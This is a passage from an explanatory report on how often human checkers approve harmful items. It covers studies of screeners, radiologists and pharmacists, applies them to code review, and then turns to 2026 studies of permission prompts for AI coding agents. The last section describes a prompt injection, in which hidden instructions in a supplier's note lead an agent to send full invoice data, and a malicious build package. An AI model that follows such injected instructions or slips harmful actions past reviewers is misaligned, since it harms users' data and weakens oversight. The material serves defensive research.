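F(*p*) = F₁ + (F₁ − F₂) × ln(*p*₁ / *p*) / ln(*p*₂ / *p*₁)

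where F₁ is the false-accept rate at the lower measured prevalence *p*₁, and F₂ is the rate at the higher one, *p*₂.

This correction needs an assumption about the part of the curve that nobody measured. If the false-accept rate instead changes linearly with prevalence, the estimate is 30%, because the rate rose by 8 percentage points as prevalence fell by 12 and would rise by only 2 more over the last 3. The logarithmic version has better support at low prevalence. Caruso and colleagues found a roughly linear relationship between the criterion shift and the gap in prevalence, but every comparison had one prevalence near 50%, and few had one below 1%. Publishing both estimates is safest.

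Extrapolation also magnifies chance errors. With 200 planted changes at each rate, the 95% range around the logarithmic estimate of 36% runs from about 22% to 50%. A third seeding rate could in principle help distinguish the two curves, but at a prevalence of 2% they predict 32% and 29%, and telling these apart would take thousands of planted changes. A team gains more by planting changes as rarely as is practical, because it then has to extrapolate less far.

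The comparison is fair only if prevalence is the main thing that differs between the two periods. Teams or weeks should be assigned to seeding rates at random. The first 50 or so changes after a switch should not count, since reviewers need time to adjust, and laboratory experiments often allow 50 practice trials. Holding back feedback until the measurement is over also helps, because reviewers who haven't been told that they approved a planted change have no reason to think that harmful changes have become more common.

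The planted changes should cover many kinds of harm, in roughly their real proportions. If every planted change lacks a permission check, reviewers will start looking for missing permission checks. The measured rate of wrong approvals will then be too low for that fault and won't measure how often reviewers miss others. In the 2007 study by Wolfe and others, for example, a water bottle that appeared in 44% of bags did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%.

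A check based on signal detection theory takes less work. If prevalence changes only the reviewer's criterion for rejecting a change, a team can measure sensitivity on a test set and estimate the criterion from its ordinary review logs. Suppose a reviewer rejects 90% of the harmful changes and 10% of the harmless ones in a test set that is half harmful, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of 2.56. In the real queue, where 1% of changes are harmful, the same reviewer rejects 3% of all changes. With that sensitivity and rejection rate, the reviewer must be rejecting about 2.3% of harmless changes and approving about 28% of harmful ones, nearly three times the 10% approved in the test.

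This method doesn't require planting harmful changes in the real queue, but it assumes that sensitivity stays the same and that the evidence for harmful and harmless changes follows two normal curves of equal width. Chen and Howe read the radiologists' data as showing that sensitivity falls at low prevalence. If so, the true rate would be higher than 28%. The logs must also separate rejections for suspected harm from rejections for untidy code, or the reviewer will look stricter about harm than they are.

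A test set with many harmful changes is more useful for comparing reviewers than for estimating their error rates. Peltier and Becker scored each student by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate. The average score fell from 0.56 at a prevalence of 50% to 0.40 at 10%, but students' scores at the two prevalences correlated at 0.67. Each student saw only 27 targets at each prevalence, so a longer test would probably have shown a stronger correlation.

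### From pictures to code

There are good reasons to expect a prevalence effect in code review. Caruso and colleagues found no clear difference in the effect between professionals and novices, or between medical images and simulated baggage. They also cite studies that found the effect in people watching for road hazards and in people checking whether two photographs show the same face. Expecting nothing to be wrong could affect people reading code as easily as people inspecting images.

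The size of the effect is much less certain, because a harmful change has no fixed appearance. Someone searching for a T knows its shape, and the cancers in Kunar and colleagues' experiments were obvious to anyone who looked straight at them. But a reviewer can look straight at a faulty line and not see what is wrong with it, and some faults are missing lines. A reviewer who lacks the knowledge to recognise a fault will miss it however often they expect faults to occur. If most misses in code review are of this sort, the false-accept rate may hardly change with prevalence.

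Reviewers also reject changes for many reasons besides harm. A person searching bags of which 1% contain a target almost never has a reason to answer "yes", but a code reviewer may ask for revisions several times a day. Asking for revisions this often could keep reviewers attentive, but it could also direct their attention to style and naming without helping them catch harmful changes, just as having water bottles to find did not help searchers find guns.

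Rarity might instead make reviewers stricter. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without feedback. As one category became rarer, people widened it to include milder cases. A reviewer who rarely sees a dangerous change might similarly start to treat small risks as dangerous, which would lower the false-accept rate and raise the false-reject rate. Deciding whether a change is harmful is partly this kind of judgment, and reviewers usually make it without feedback. A team therefore cannot use a correction factor from visual search, such as the rise from 7% to 30%, and has to compare error rates at different seeding rates in its own queue.

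## Measuring how the rate changes with workload

A false-accept rate measured in a quiet month may underestimate the rate in a busy one. Workload can raise the rate in three ways: a reviewer may have less time for each change, may have gone longer without a break, or may already have judged many changes that day. These causes need different remedies. For example, a break may help a tired reviewer, but it won't help one who has five minutes to review a change that needs twenty.

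Most of the evidence comes from airports, radiology and pharmacies. Performance declines most clearly when people work fast for a long time. Many of the studies are small, and several found no effect.

### Why the three quantities are hard to separate

While a reviewer works without a break,

minutes since the break = changes judged since the break × minutes per change

Changing one of the three therefore changes at least one of the others. Suppose Ines reviews for two hours. At 12 minutes per change she gets through 10, and at 6 minutes she gets through 20. If she misses more at the faster pace, the cause could be the shorter time per change or the 10 extra changes. Comparing only her tenth change at each pace doesn't solve the problem, because she reaches it after two hours at the slower pace and after one hour at the faster one.

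In *Workload, Error Detection, and Experienced Stress in a Simulated Pharmacy Verification Task* (2002), Reilley, Grasha and Schafer had 102 trained college-aged volunteers check simulated prescriptions for two hours. Some checked 72 prescriptions, or one every 100 seconds, and others checked 120, or one every 60 seconds. The busier group was modestly worse at detecting errors and had particular trouble with data-entry mistakes. This group had less time per prescription and also checked more of them, so the totals can't separate the effects of the two.

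Records of ordinary work are even harder to interpret, because people partly choose their own pace. *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers* (Speed, Silva and colleagues, 2015) describes a test in which 187 US airport officers examined X-ray images for two hours without a break. The slowest officer examined 85 bags and the fastest examined 1,000. Someone who works slowly may be careful, tired or unsure, so a pace people choose may affect errors differently from one a manager imposes.

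### Less time per item

The most direct test is to make people hurry. Applied Radiology's *The tradeoff dilemma* describes a pilot study of five radiologists reading CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. Each read 12 scans at normal speed and another 12 of similar difficulty at twice that speed. They made 6 major misses in 60 reports at normal speed (10%) and 16 in 60 at double speed (27%). Four of the five did worse at double speed.

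With only 60 reports at each speed, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 30 percentage points. The figures are also misses per scan, whereas a false-accept rate would include only scans with something to find.

A similar experiment on students found no clear effect of time pressure on accuracy. In *An investigation to ascertain whether or not time pressure influences the accuracy*, Whitaker and Cox gave 21 final-year student radiographers 30 X-ray images of limbs and pelvises, half of them abnormal. Seven students had 15 seconds per image, seven had 30, and seven had no time limit.

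| Time per image | False-accept rate | False-reject rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 20% | 14% |
| 30 seconds | 17% | 26% |
| Unlimited | 24% | 27% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and with seven people in each group, one weak student could shift an average noticeably. But the low false-reject rate at 15 seconds matches an earlier experiment that Whitaker and Cox summarise, in which 14 radiologists raised fewer false alarms under time pressure. Nearly all of them coped with half their usual time, though they said they couldn't have kept it up. People in a hurry may report fewer problems, real or not, so a team that tracked only false rejects could think its reviewers had improved.

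Studies of radiologists working at their own pace show little link between speed and accuracy. *Computed tomographic colonography* covers 4,862 bowel scans and compares each radiologist's polyp detection rate with the time they spent on scans without polyps. Each 16% increase in time was associated with a detection rate only 1% higher. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a study that compared scans that had reporting errors with similar scans that had none. The CT scans with errors took 25.8 minutes on average, compared with 25.0 minutes for those without.

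That comparison could easily hide an effect of haste. Radiologists presumably spend longer on difficult scans, which produce more errors, so the longer times on those scans could cancel out the shorter times on rushed ones. The comparison also included only 27 CT scans and 30 X-rays with errors. Muroff and Berlin, quoted in Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, complain that much of the research on reading speed covers too few radiologists and scans to generalise from safely.

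Pharmacists' checking is closer to code review, because they compare an item with a written request. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Two thirds of pharmacists miss at least one of five dispensing errors* (2014) reports an experiment in which 103 community pharmacists each had 25 minutes to check 50 medicines against prescriptions, or 30 seconds per medicine. The researchers had hidden five errors among the medicines. Only 36 pharmacists found all five, and the group missed about 17% of the errors.

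Everyone had the same time limit, but the researchers added different mental loads. Some pharmacists had to memorise numbers while checking, and some had a five-minute interruption.

| Condition | Hidden errors missed |
|---|---|
| No distraction | 10% |
| Five-minute interruption | 30% |
| Other distractions, such as memorising numbers | No significant difference from no distraction |

The effect of interruptions is less certain than the table suggests. Family (2013), in *The effects of mental workload on medicines safety*, describes what appears to be the same experiment and concludes that distractions did not affect detection. The thesis links higher mental workload to missed errors only among the 93 pharmacy students who also took part. Each person had only five errors to find, so a gap of 20 percentage points means one more missed error per pharmacist.

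### Longer since a break

Psychologists call a decline in detection during a long watch the vigilance decrement. In an experiment from the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like dial for rare jumps of its hand. They missed more and more jumps over the first half hour, and short breaks restored their performance.

Speed and colleagues point out that inspecting bags is a different kind of task from a typical vigilance experiment, where the signal disappears within a second or two and a moment's inattention is enough to miss it. An X-ray image stays on the screen until the screener has decided, just as a code change stays there until the reviewer has decided.

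Even so, airport screeners can get worse over a session. Meuter and Lacherez used threat image projection to follow screeners for up to 30 minutes, and *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) summarises their results. At a slow pace, the hit rate stayed stable. When screeners judged more than 5.4 images a minute, it fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30, so the false-accept rate rose from 6% to 13%. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, puts the start of the decline at about ten minutes.

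CASRA then ran its own test with screeners from Oslo Airport, who judged simulated images for 60 minutes, with up to 12 seconds per image. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of screening, and the other had no breaks. The hit rate stayed stable in both groups, and false alarms fell slightly during the first 20 minutes. The group without breaks felt more stressed (1.7 against 1.4 on a scale of 1 to 5). The journal version, *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, reports the same result. But the screeners knew they were being tested, and they had to keep going for an hour only once.

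Buser and colleagues therefore moved the experiment to real work. For four months, 22 screeners at an international airport judged bags for up to 60 minutes at a time, in a quiet room away from the checkpoint, while 19 others kept to about 20 minutes. The two groups' average hit rates were almost identical, at 85.5% and 85.7%. Within the longer sessions, however, the effect of time depended on pace. These false-accept rates for a typical screener follow from the study's odds ratios:

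| Pace | Earlier in the session | Later in the session |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 13% | 12% |
| Average | 13% | 15% |
| Fast | 13% | 19% |

"Slow" and "fast" mean one standard deviation below and above the average pace, and "earlier" and "later" mean one standard deviation before and after the average time into the session. Only the rise at the fast pace is statistically significant.

The cause is less certain because the study measured pace as the number of images a screener had judged per minute, so a screener who hurried for any reason would count as having a high load. Screeners could also stop when they felt tired, and they ended 129 of the 1,170 longer sessions for reasons of their own. The data from later minutes therefore come disproportionately from screeners who still felt fine, which also makes the cause less certain and could hide part of the decline.

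To explain the decline, Buser and colleagues prefer a theory by Rubinstein, in which people save effort by deciding faster and reporting fewer threats. This fits the screeners' behavior, since they became faster and sent fewer bags for a hand search. Boredom should have caused the largest decline when there were few images to judge, but the decline was largest when there were many. Simply running out of attention should not have made screeners faster.

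Four hours of continuous screening had similar effects. In *Temporal Effects in a Security Inspection Task*, Ghylin, Drury and colleagues analysed a test in which 66 screeners judged images for four hours or until they had seen 1,000. Hits and false alarms both fell, and the sensitivity measure A′ did not change, so the screeners had mainly become more reluctant to report a threat. They also spent less time searching each image the longer they worked without a break, even though nobody had set a faster pace.

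The same paper reviews studies of industrial inspection with conflicting results. Inspectors using a fluorescent dye to look for cracks detected fewer as time passed, but trained participants in a laboratory version of the task did not. A study of equipment inspectors found no difference between work periods of 30 and 90 minutes. People checking chicken carcasses improved at first, then slowly declined to below their starting level over more than an hour. A team that compares the first few changes reviewed after a break with later ones may therefore see reviewers improve and miss a decline that starts later.

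Radiologists' accuracy depends on how much they have to read. Researchers quoted in an AuntMinnie article looked for changes during reading sessions in five datasets. Sensitivity fell in two datasets, and specificity (the share of healthy cases correctly called healthy) rose in two. The largest effect came when radiologists read 100 chest CT scans, each made up of many images, under a time limit. Shorter sets of 27 to 50 mammograms showed no such decline, and sensitivity rose in the sets of 27.

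Taylor-Phillips and colleagues reasoned that two radiologists who read a batch of mammograms in the same order will both be tired when they reach the same women. In their 2016 trial of more than a million women in England, the second radiologist read some batches in reverse order to avoid this. It made no difference to the number of cancers found. The trial is strong evidence that reordering mammograms doesn't help, but it doesn't rule out fatigue in longer sessions or harder tasks, because a typical batch contained only a few dozen cases.

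### More items in a day

Errors often seem more common on busy days, but this could happen even if the error rate per scan stayed the same, because more scans give more chances for at least one error. AuntMinnie's *Higher neuro reading volume leads to more diagnostic errors* reports that radiologists had read an average of 46.6 scans on shifts with an error and 34.1 on shifts without one. That difference alone doesn't show that the error rate per scan rose with workload.

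Suppose half of all shifts have 20 scans and half have 60, and every scan has a 1% chance of an error. Then 18% of the short shifts and 45% of the long ones will have at least one error. Shifts with an error will average 49 scans, and shifts without one will average 36. That gap is as large as the real one, even though volume has no effect on the error rate in this example. A study of volume therefore has to divide errors by scans, or misses by abnormal scans.

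One comparison in the article avoids this problem. Shifts on which a radiologist overlooked something averaged 49.5 scans, while shifts on which a radiologist saw something but misinterpreted it averaged 43.3. More chances for error would affect both kinds equally, so the difference suggests that volume makes people overlook things more than it makes them misinterpret what they see.

Shao, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Workload of pharmacists and the performance of pharmacy services*, used seven years of records from two large medical centres in Taiwan. Pharmacists there reviewed doctors' prescriptions and suggested corrections. For each additional prescription per pharmacist per day, the rate of suggestions fell by about 2%.

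This is not a hit rate, because nobody knows how many prescriptions had problems. If the share with problems stayed constant, pharmacists who caught 80% of the problems would catch about 72% with five more prescriptions a day, and their false-accept rate would rise from 20% to about 28%. That share may have changed, though, because the hospitals improved their prescribing software during the same years.

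Dispensing errors are cases where the pharmacist supplies the wrong drug or amount. Up to 2015, the hospitals recorded fewer of these errors per prescription when pharmacists were busier, but from 2016 they recorded slightly more at busy times. It seems more likely that busy pharmacists noticed or reported fewer errors in the early years than that they made fewer. One hospital recorded 13 errors per 10,000 prescriptions and the other only 1, which also suggests differences in reporting.

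A Chinese study, *Prescribing errors in electronic prescriptions for outpatients intercepted by pharmacists* (Yang, Liao and colleagues, 2019), found no effect of workload on doctors' prescribing errors. Among 150,611 prescriptions at a women and children's hospital, the error rate was 0.35% when doctors had a low workload and 0.32% when they had a high one. The study counted errors that pharmacists caught, so these rates describe the doctors writing prescriptions, not the pharmacists checking them.

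The result is uncertain even for doctors, because each pharmacist checked about 60 prescriptions an hour and must have missed some errors. Suppose doctors made errors in 0.40% of prescriptions at quiet times and 0.50% at busy times. If pharmacists caught 87.5% of the errors at quiet times but only 64% at busy times, the recorded rates would be 0.35% and 0.32%. A software team that counts the faults its reviewers report could have the same problem. A flat count might mean that workload does no harm, or that authors make more mistakes and reviewers catch a smaller share.

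### Repeated alerts

Hospital software warns doctors and pharmacists about allergies, drug interactions and unusual doses. Staff who see too many warnings may start to dismiss them without reading them, which is called alert fatigue. *Health Information Technology Use and Patient Safety* (Galt, Fuji and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2008 survey in which Nebraska pharmacists said excessive alerts made them ignore warnings. Only a quarter of those invited responded, and the survey recorded opinions instead of measuring behaviour.

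Ancker and colleagues measured the effect on primary care clinicians in 2017. The clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same visit. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. The researchers found no separate effect of overall workload, which suggests that uninformative repetition reduced acceptance more than being busy did.

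The Taiwanese records also suggest that workload matters. Each additional prescription per pharmacist per day was associated with about 4% fewer suggestions on problems the software had flagged and 3% fewer on problems it had not, so the alerts evidently did not keep busy pharmacists from missing problems.

An ignored alert counts as a false accept only if the warning was right. If 95 of 100 alerts are irrelevant, a doctor who dismisses 95 of them may be dismissing only the irrelevant ones or may be dismissing alerts at random. An override rate, like an approval rate, therefore doesn't measure how many decisions were wrong. The same problem applies to approval rates for an AI agent's permission requests, which people may approve more readily as a session goes on.

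### Limits that regulators set

Several regulators cap the workload of people who check things, but they cap different quantities.

| Who | Limit | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Airport screeners in the EU | Normally 20 minutes of images, then at least 10 minutes without any | Time since a break |
| US laboratory staff who read Pap smears | 100 slides in 24 hours, over at least 8 hours | Number of items and average pace |
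| Pharmacists in Japan | 40 prescriptions a day | Number of items |
| Pharmacists in Taiwan's medical centres | 40 inpatient or 70 outpatient prescriptions a day | Number of items |

Buser and colleagues write that the 20-minute limit does not come from research on X-ray images. An airport security expert told them that it probably derives from vigilance experiments, in which performance often drops after about 15 minutes. US airport officers work 30-minute turns.

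After their field study, Buser and colleagues suggested allowing screening sessions of 30 to 40 minutes if other airports get the same results. Screeners who answered their survey thought about 32 minutes was ideal and said that screening became difficult after 39. Limiting the pace would have made little difference to the overall hit rate at this airport, because misses rose only at a fast pace and only 15% of images came that fast. Differences between individual screeners affected the hit rate far more than pace did.

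Daily caps have a similar weakness. *Mental demands of pediatric hospital pharmacy staff have varying effects*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), notes that earlier studies had found no link between prescription volume and medication safety. It warns that limiting volume without considering how demanding the work is could be expensive and miss the real problem. Forty routine prescriptions may be easier to check than ten complicated ones, and the same is surely true of code changes.

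The US rule for Pap smears partly deals with this. The 100 slides it allows, at an average of 4.8 minutes each, are a maximum and not a target. Each laboratory must set a personal limit for every technologist, based partly on rechecks of that person's negative smears, and reassess it at least every six months.

### Plotting the false-accept rate against load

To draw a useful plot, a team needs changes it knows are harmful, such as planted ones. For each one, it records the reviewer's decision, the time available, the minutes since the last break, the number of changes already judged that day, the reviewer's name and the difficulty of the change. The time spent is also worth recording, but it should not replace the time available, because reviewers may slow down when they notice something suspicious.

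The false-accept rate goes on the vertical axis and one measure of load on the horizontal axis. It helps to divide the harmful changes into four or five equal groups, from lowest load to highest, and plot a point with its 95% range for each group. These ranges are wide: if a reviewer approved 10 of 50 harmful changes in one group, the measured rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 33%. A second line should show the false-reject rate for harmless changes at the same loads.

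Three such plots from ordinary records will still mix the three quantities. Separating them requires an experiment in which chance decides the load:

| Quantity to test | What to vary at random | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Time per change | A short or a long time limit | The first change of the day |
| Time since a break | A break or no break after the 10th change | The 11th change, at the same pace |
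| Number already judged | 10 or 30 changes earlier in the day | The first change after a break, at the same pace |

Someone who has judged 30 changes at the same pace has also worked three times as long, so the last comparison can't separate the number of changes from the total hours worked. Each comparison also uses only one change per reviewer per day, which makes it slow. A statistical model can use all the changes instead. A common choice is logistic regression, which Buser and colleagues also used for hit rates:

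ln[*F* / (1 − *F*)] = *a* + *b*₁*T* + *b*₂*B* + *b*₃*N* + *b*₄*TB* + reviewer + difficulty

*F* is the false-accept rate, *T* the minutes available per change, *B* the minutes since a break and *N* the number already judged. The term *TB* lets the effect of a long session depend on pace, as it did at the airports. The last two terms allow for differences between reviewers and between changes. Pace and breaks still need to be varied at random, because if everyone who works fast also skips breaks, no formula can separate their effects.

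Even a careful plot can be misleading if the changes or the reviewers differ between quiet and busy times. Hard cases may be more common at certain hours. In a study of 1,006 X-rays, *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs*, subtle findings were most common between 3 and 4 p.m., at 44%. Suppose reviewers approve 10% of obvious harmful changes and 40% of subtle ones, however busy they are. If 20% of harmful changes are subtle at quiet times and 50% at busy times, the false-accept rate will rise from 16% to 25% even though workload has no effect on the reviewers. Planting the same mix of obvious and subtle changes at all times prevents this.

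Staffing can hide the effect of workload on the false-accept rate. For example, if being busy adds 10 percentage points to everyone's rate but a manager puts the best reviewers on the busiest shifts, the measured rate on those shifts may be no higher than on quiet ones.

| | Quiet shift | Busy shift |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced reviewers' false-accept rate | 10% | 20% |
| New reviewers' false-accept rate | 30% | 40% |
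| Share of changes that experienced reviewers judge | 25% | 75% |
| Overall false-accept rate | 25% | 25% |

The overall rate is flat although every reviewer gets worse. Comparing each reviewer's busy periods with that same person's quiet ones reveals the effect.

Planting a fixed number of harmful changes per day creates another problem. Two planted changes are 10% of a queue of 20 but only 2% of a queue of 100. People miss a larger share of harmful changes when such changes are rare, so the miss rate could rise on busy days for that reason alone. The team should plant a fixed share of the queue instead.

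The criterion may also shift, as it did for Ghylin and colleagues' screeners, who reported fewer threats of every kind as the hours passed. A measure of sensitivity should show whether busy reviewers have become worse at recognising harm or only more reluctant to reject, but the answer can depend on the measure. Sterchi and his co-authors favour one called d_a for X-ray images. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, cite evidence that it is more valid than d′ or A′ when the criterion moves:

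d_a = √[2 / (1 + *s*²)] × [z(hit rate) − *s* × z(false-alarm rate)]

Here *s* is the spread of the evidence for harmless items divided by the spread for harmful ones. If the two are equal, *s* is 1 and d_a is the same as d′. For X-ray images, *s* is about 0.6, because threats vary more than harmless bags do. In this made-up example, the two measures disagree:

| | Quiet day | Busy day |
|---|---|---|
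| False-accept rate | 20% | 30% |
| False-reject rate | 10% | 4% |
| d′ | 2.12 | 2.28 |
| d_a with *s* = 0.6 | 1.95 | 1.91 |

The reviewer's ability to recognise harm has improved slightly as measured by d′ and declined slightly as measured by d_a. Both changes are small, so most of the extra false accepts occur because the reviewer has become more reluctant to reject. The value *s* = 0.6 may not be right for code. A team can estimate its own value by asking reviewers how confident they are in each decision, which gives hit and false-alarm rates at several cut-offs. It can then convert the rates to z values, plot hits against false alarms and fit a line, whose slope is *s*.

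## What studies of AI agents' permission prompts have found

A coding agent working on a bug may need to install a package, delete old files or send data to a server. It may first show the user a permission prompt, which displays the command and lets the user allow or refuse it. Like code changes, these prompts arrive in large numbers and are rarely harmful, though judging a command takes seconds and reviewing a code change can take many minutes. Researchers can safely plant a harmful prompt by changing only the text that the user sees.

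Three studies from 2026 measured how often people approve harmful requests from AI agents. The false-accept rates ranged from 24% to 86%, depending partly on how rare the harmful requests were and what the screen showed.

### One dangerous command per session

The largest study appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement about the company's coding agent. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's decision. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

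Of 1,053 testers, 910 approved the command and 143 refused it, which gives a false-accept rate of 86.4%, with a 95% range of about 84% to 88%. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

With so many testers, chance matters much less than how closely the test resembled real work. The testers used an environment set up for the study, where a bad command could not damage their own projects, and this may have made them more willing to approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission prompts, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment.

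Other features of the test may have made the rate too low. People who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas a real harmful command may look like a sensible step in the task.

The testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, but Anthropic did not report how often they refused harmless ones, so it is unclear how well they distinguished the two. If they refused 3% of harmless commands, which is the share of all prompts that Claude Code's users refuse in ordinary work, their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.8, which is poor but better than guessing. If they refused 13.6% of harmless commands too, they did no better than guessing.

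Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study also can't show how much people differ. Everyone may have about a one-in-seven chance of refusing a dangerous command, or one tester in seven may read every prompt while the rest read none. Which is true matters to an organisation because choosing better reviewers would help much more in the second case.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish a high human error rate, since the article explains why the automated checker would replace prompts as the default for most individual and team plans. The number may still be right, but outsiders would find it hard to check or repeat the result because the article doesn't list the dangerous commands or describe the testers' experience.

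In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, software developer Willison (2026) accepted that constant requests for approval do not keep people safe. He criticized the automated checker, which still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The human error rate should also be confirmed independently, because the case for replacing prompts depends on it.

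Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to production systems (those that serve real users). That advice is hard to reconcile with a study in which people caught one dangerous command in seven, unless people review much more carefully when the stakes are obvious. They may do so, since 76.6% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. But nobody has measured whether that extra care lowers the false-accept rate.

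### Fewer refusals after 50 prompts

The false-accept rate was about 83% among testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session and about 95% among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

The two rates may differ because answering prompts wears people down, or because the rates come from different people, since each tester saw only one dangerous command. Only testers whose sessions produced more than 50 prompts could see the command that late, and these testers may have been less careful from the start. For example, testers who approve everything quickly may get through more prompts.

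The refusal rate could have fallen as it did in the study without any tester becoming less careful. For example, careful testers might refuse 25% of dangerous commands and hasty ones 5%, however many prompts they had answered. If 60% of the testers who met the command early were careful, that group would refuse 17%. If all those who met it after 50 prompts were hasty, they would refuse 5%.

A fairer comparison would include only testers whose sessions went past 50 prompts and would randomly assign each to see the dangerous command early or late. Anthropic's article does not report how the command was timed or how many testers were in each group.

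Even if the decline is real, its cause is unclear. A tester who has answered 50 prompts has been working for some time and has seen 50 presumably harmless commands. Tiredness, habit and a growing belief that the commands are safe would all reduce refusals.

### Approval fatigue and the 97% approval rate

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes approval fatigue as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. In March 2026 the company reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's prompts. By August the figure was 97%, which Anthropic took as a sign that many users click through without reading.

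Users who approve nearly every prompt may be paying little attention, but careful users would also approve nearly everything if harmful commands are rare. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

The company contrasts the 3% refusal rate for commands with a 39% rejection rate for plans, in which the agent outlines what it intends to do before starting. The difference suggests that people read plans and are willing to disagree with the agent. But a plan gives them far more to disagree with than a command does. They may reject a harmless plan because it changes the wrong part of the program or does more than necessary, so the 39% is not evidence that people would catch more harm by reviewing plans. Testing that would require planting harmful steps in plans and counting how many people approve them.

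What users do to avoid prompts is better evidence of fatigue. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point turned the checks off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. About half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allow any program written in a language such as Python, and such a program can do almost anything. If a quarter of dangerous commands run without a prompt and people approve 86.4% of the rest, about 90% of dangerous commands will run.

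In Salerno and colleagues' survey, people could choose several descriptions of how they handle prompts.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check which file the request names | 31.8% |
| Look mainly at the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

Nearly half of the users surveyed said they read permission requests carefully, but only 13.6% of Anthropic's testers refused a clearly dangerous command. These were different groups, and someone can read a command carefully without recognising the danger. Still, people may well overestimate their own care, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that more than a third have become less careful. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something" and said this defeated the purpose of working faster.

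Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. An AI model rated the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had requested it. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. This shows that severe harm sometimes happens in sessions where users are supposed to approve each action. The figure is not a false-accept rate, because it leaves out harmful actions that users refused and is a percentage of flagged sessions, not of harmful requests.

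### What the approval screen shows

Even an attentive user may lack the information to recognise a harmful request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks to run `cargo build`, a routine command for building a program. If the project includes a malicious package, the build can secretly read the user's login key and change the computer's settings, but the prompt shows only the command.

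Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of agents damaging, deleting or exposing files, or of flaws that would let them do so. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. Commands ran under automatic approval in 80 of these 105, and the prompt gave the user too little information in 31, with some reports involving both. The reports show ways that approval fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails, because the people who publish them are not a random sample of users.

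*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of research and commercial systems, found that most approval prompts in real products show only the raw command on one line. More informative displays exist, such as previews of file edits, but products seldom use them for commands.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether more information helps in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only the totals from some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so the user can recognise the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

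The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens. Every participant judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The d′ values in the table were calculated from the pooled counts.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests refused | d′ | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 16 seconds |
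| Also the exact details, such as the file and recipient | 43.3% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 39 seconds |
| The same facts as the third screen, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 33 seconds |

The fourth screen combined the relevant facts in a short statement. In the invoice example, the user read that the attachment came from the full invoice data and would go to the auditor. The screen did not label this a violation, so the user still had to compare it with the original instructions.

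Participants with the fourth screen approved less than half as many unsafe requests as those with the first. This was partly because they were more willing to refuse requests in general, since they also refused more safe ones. If they had kept their d′ of 1.77 but refused only 8.3% of safe requests, as the first group did, they would have approved about 35% of unsafe ones. By this estimate, better recognition of unsafe requests accounts for about 20 points of the 31-point drop, and greater strictness for the other 11. The split is rough, because the gain in d′ could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 1.1, even if all the decisions were independent.

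Most of the drop in unsafe approvals came from adding information, and it is much less certain that organising the information helped. After adjustment for differences such as task type, the fourth screen's false-accept rate was 7.9 points lower than the third's, but the 95% range runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When people had to connect several earlier steps to recognise the harm, they approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen. One short statement may not be enough to explain such a chain of events.

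More information also takes longer to read. At the median times in the study, answering 100 prompts would take about 27 minutes with the first screen and 55 minutes with the fourth. Participants rated the third and fourth screens as much more demanding. Someone who saw the fourth screen a hundred times a day might stop reading it, but a 20-minute study of 12 requests can't show whether they would. The fourth screen may therefore work best for a few important actions, with safe commands running without a prompt.

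### Approving each action or setting rules in advance

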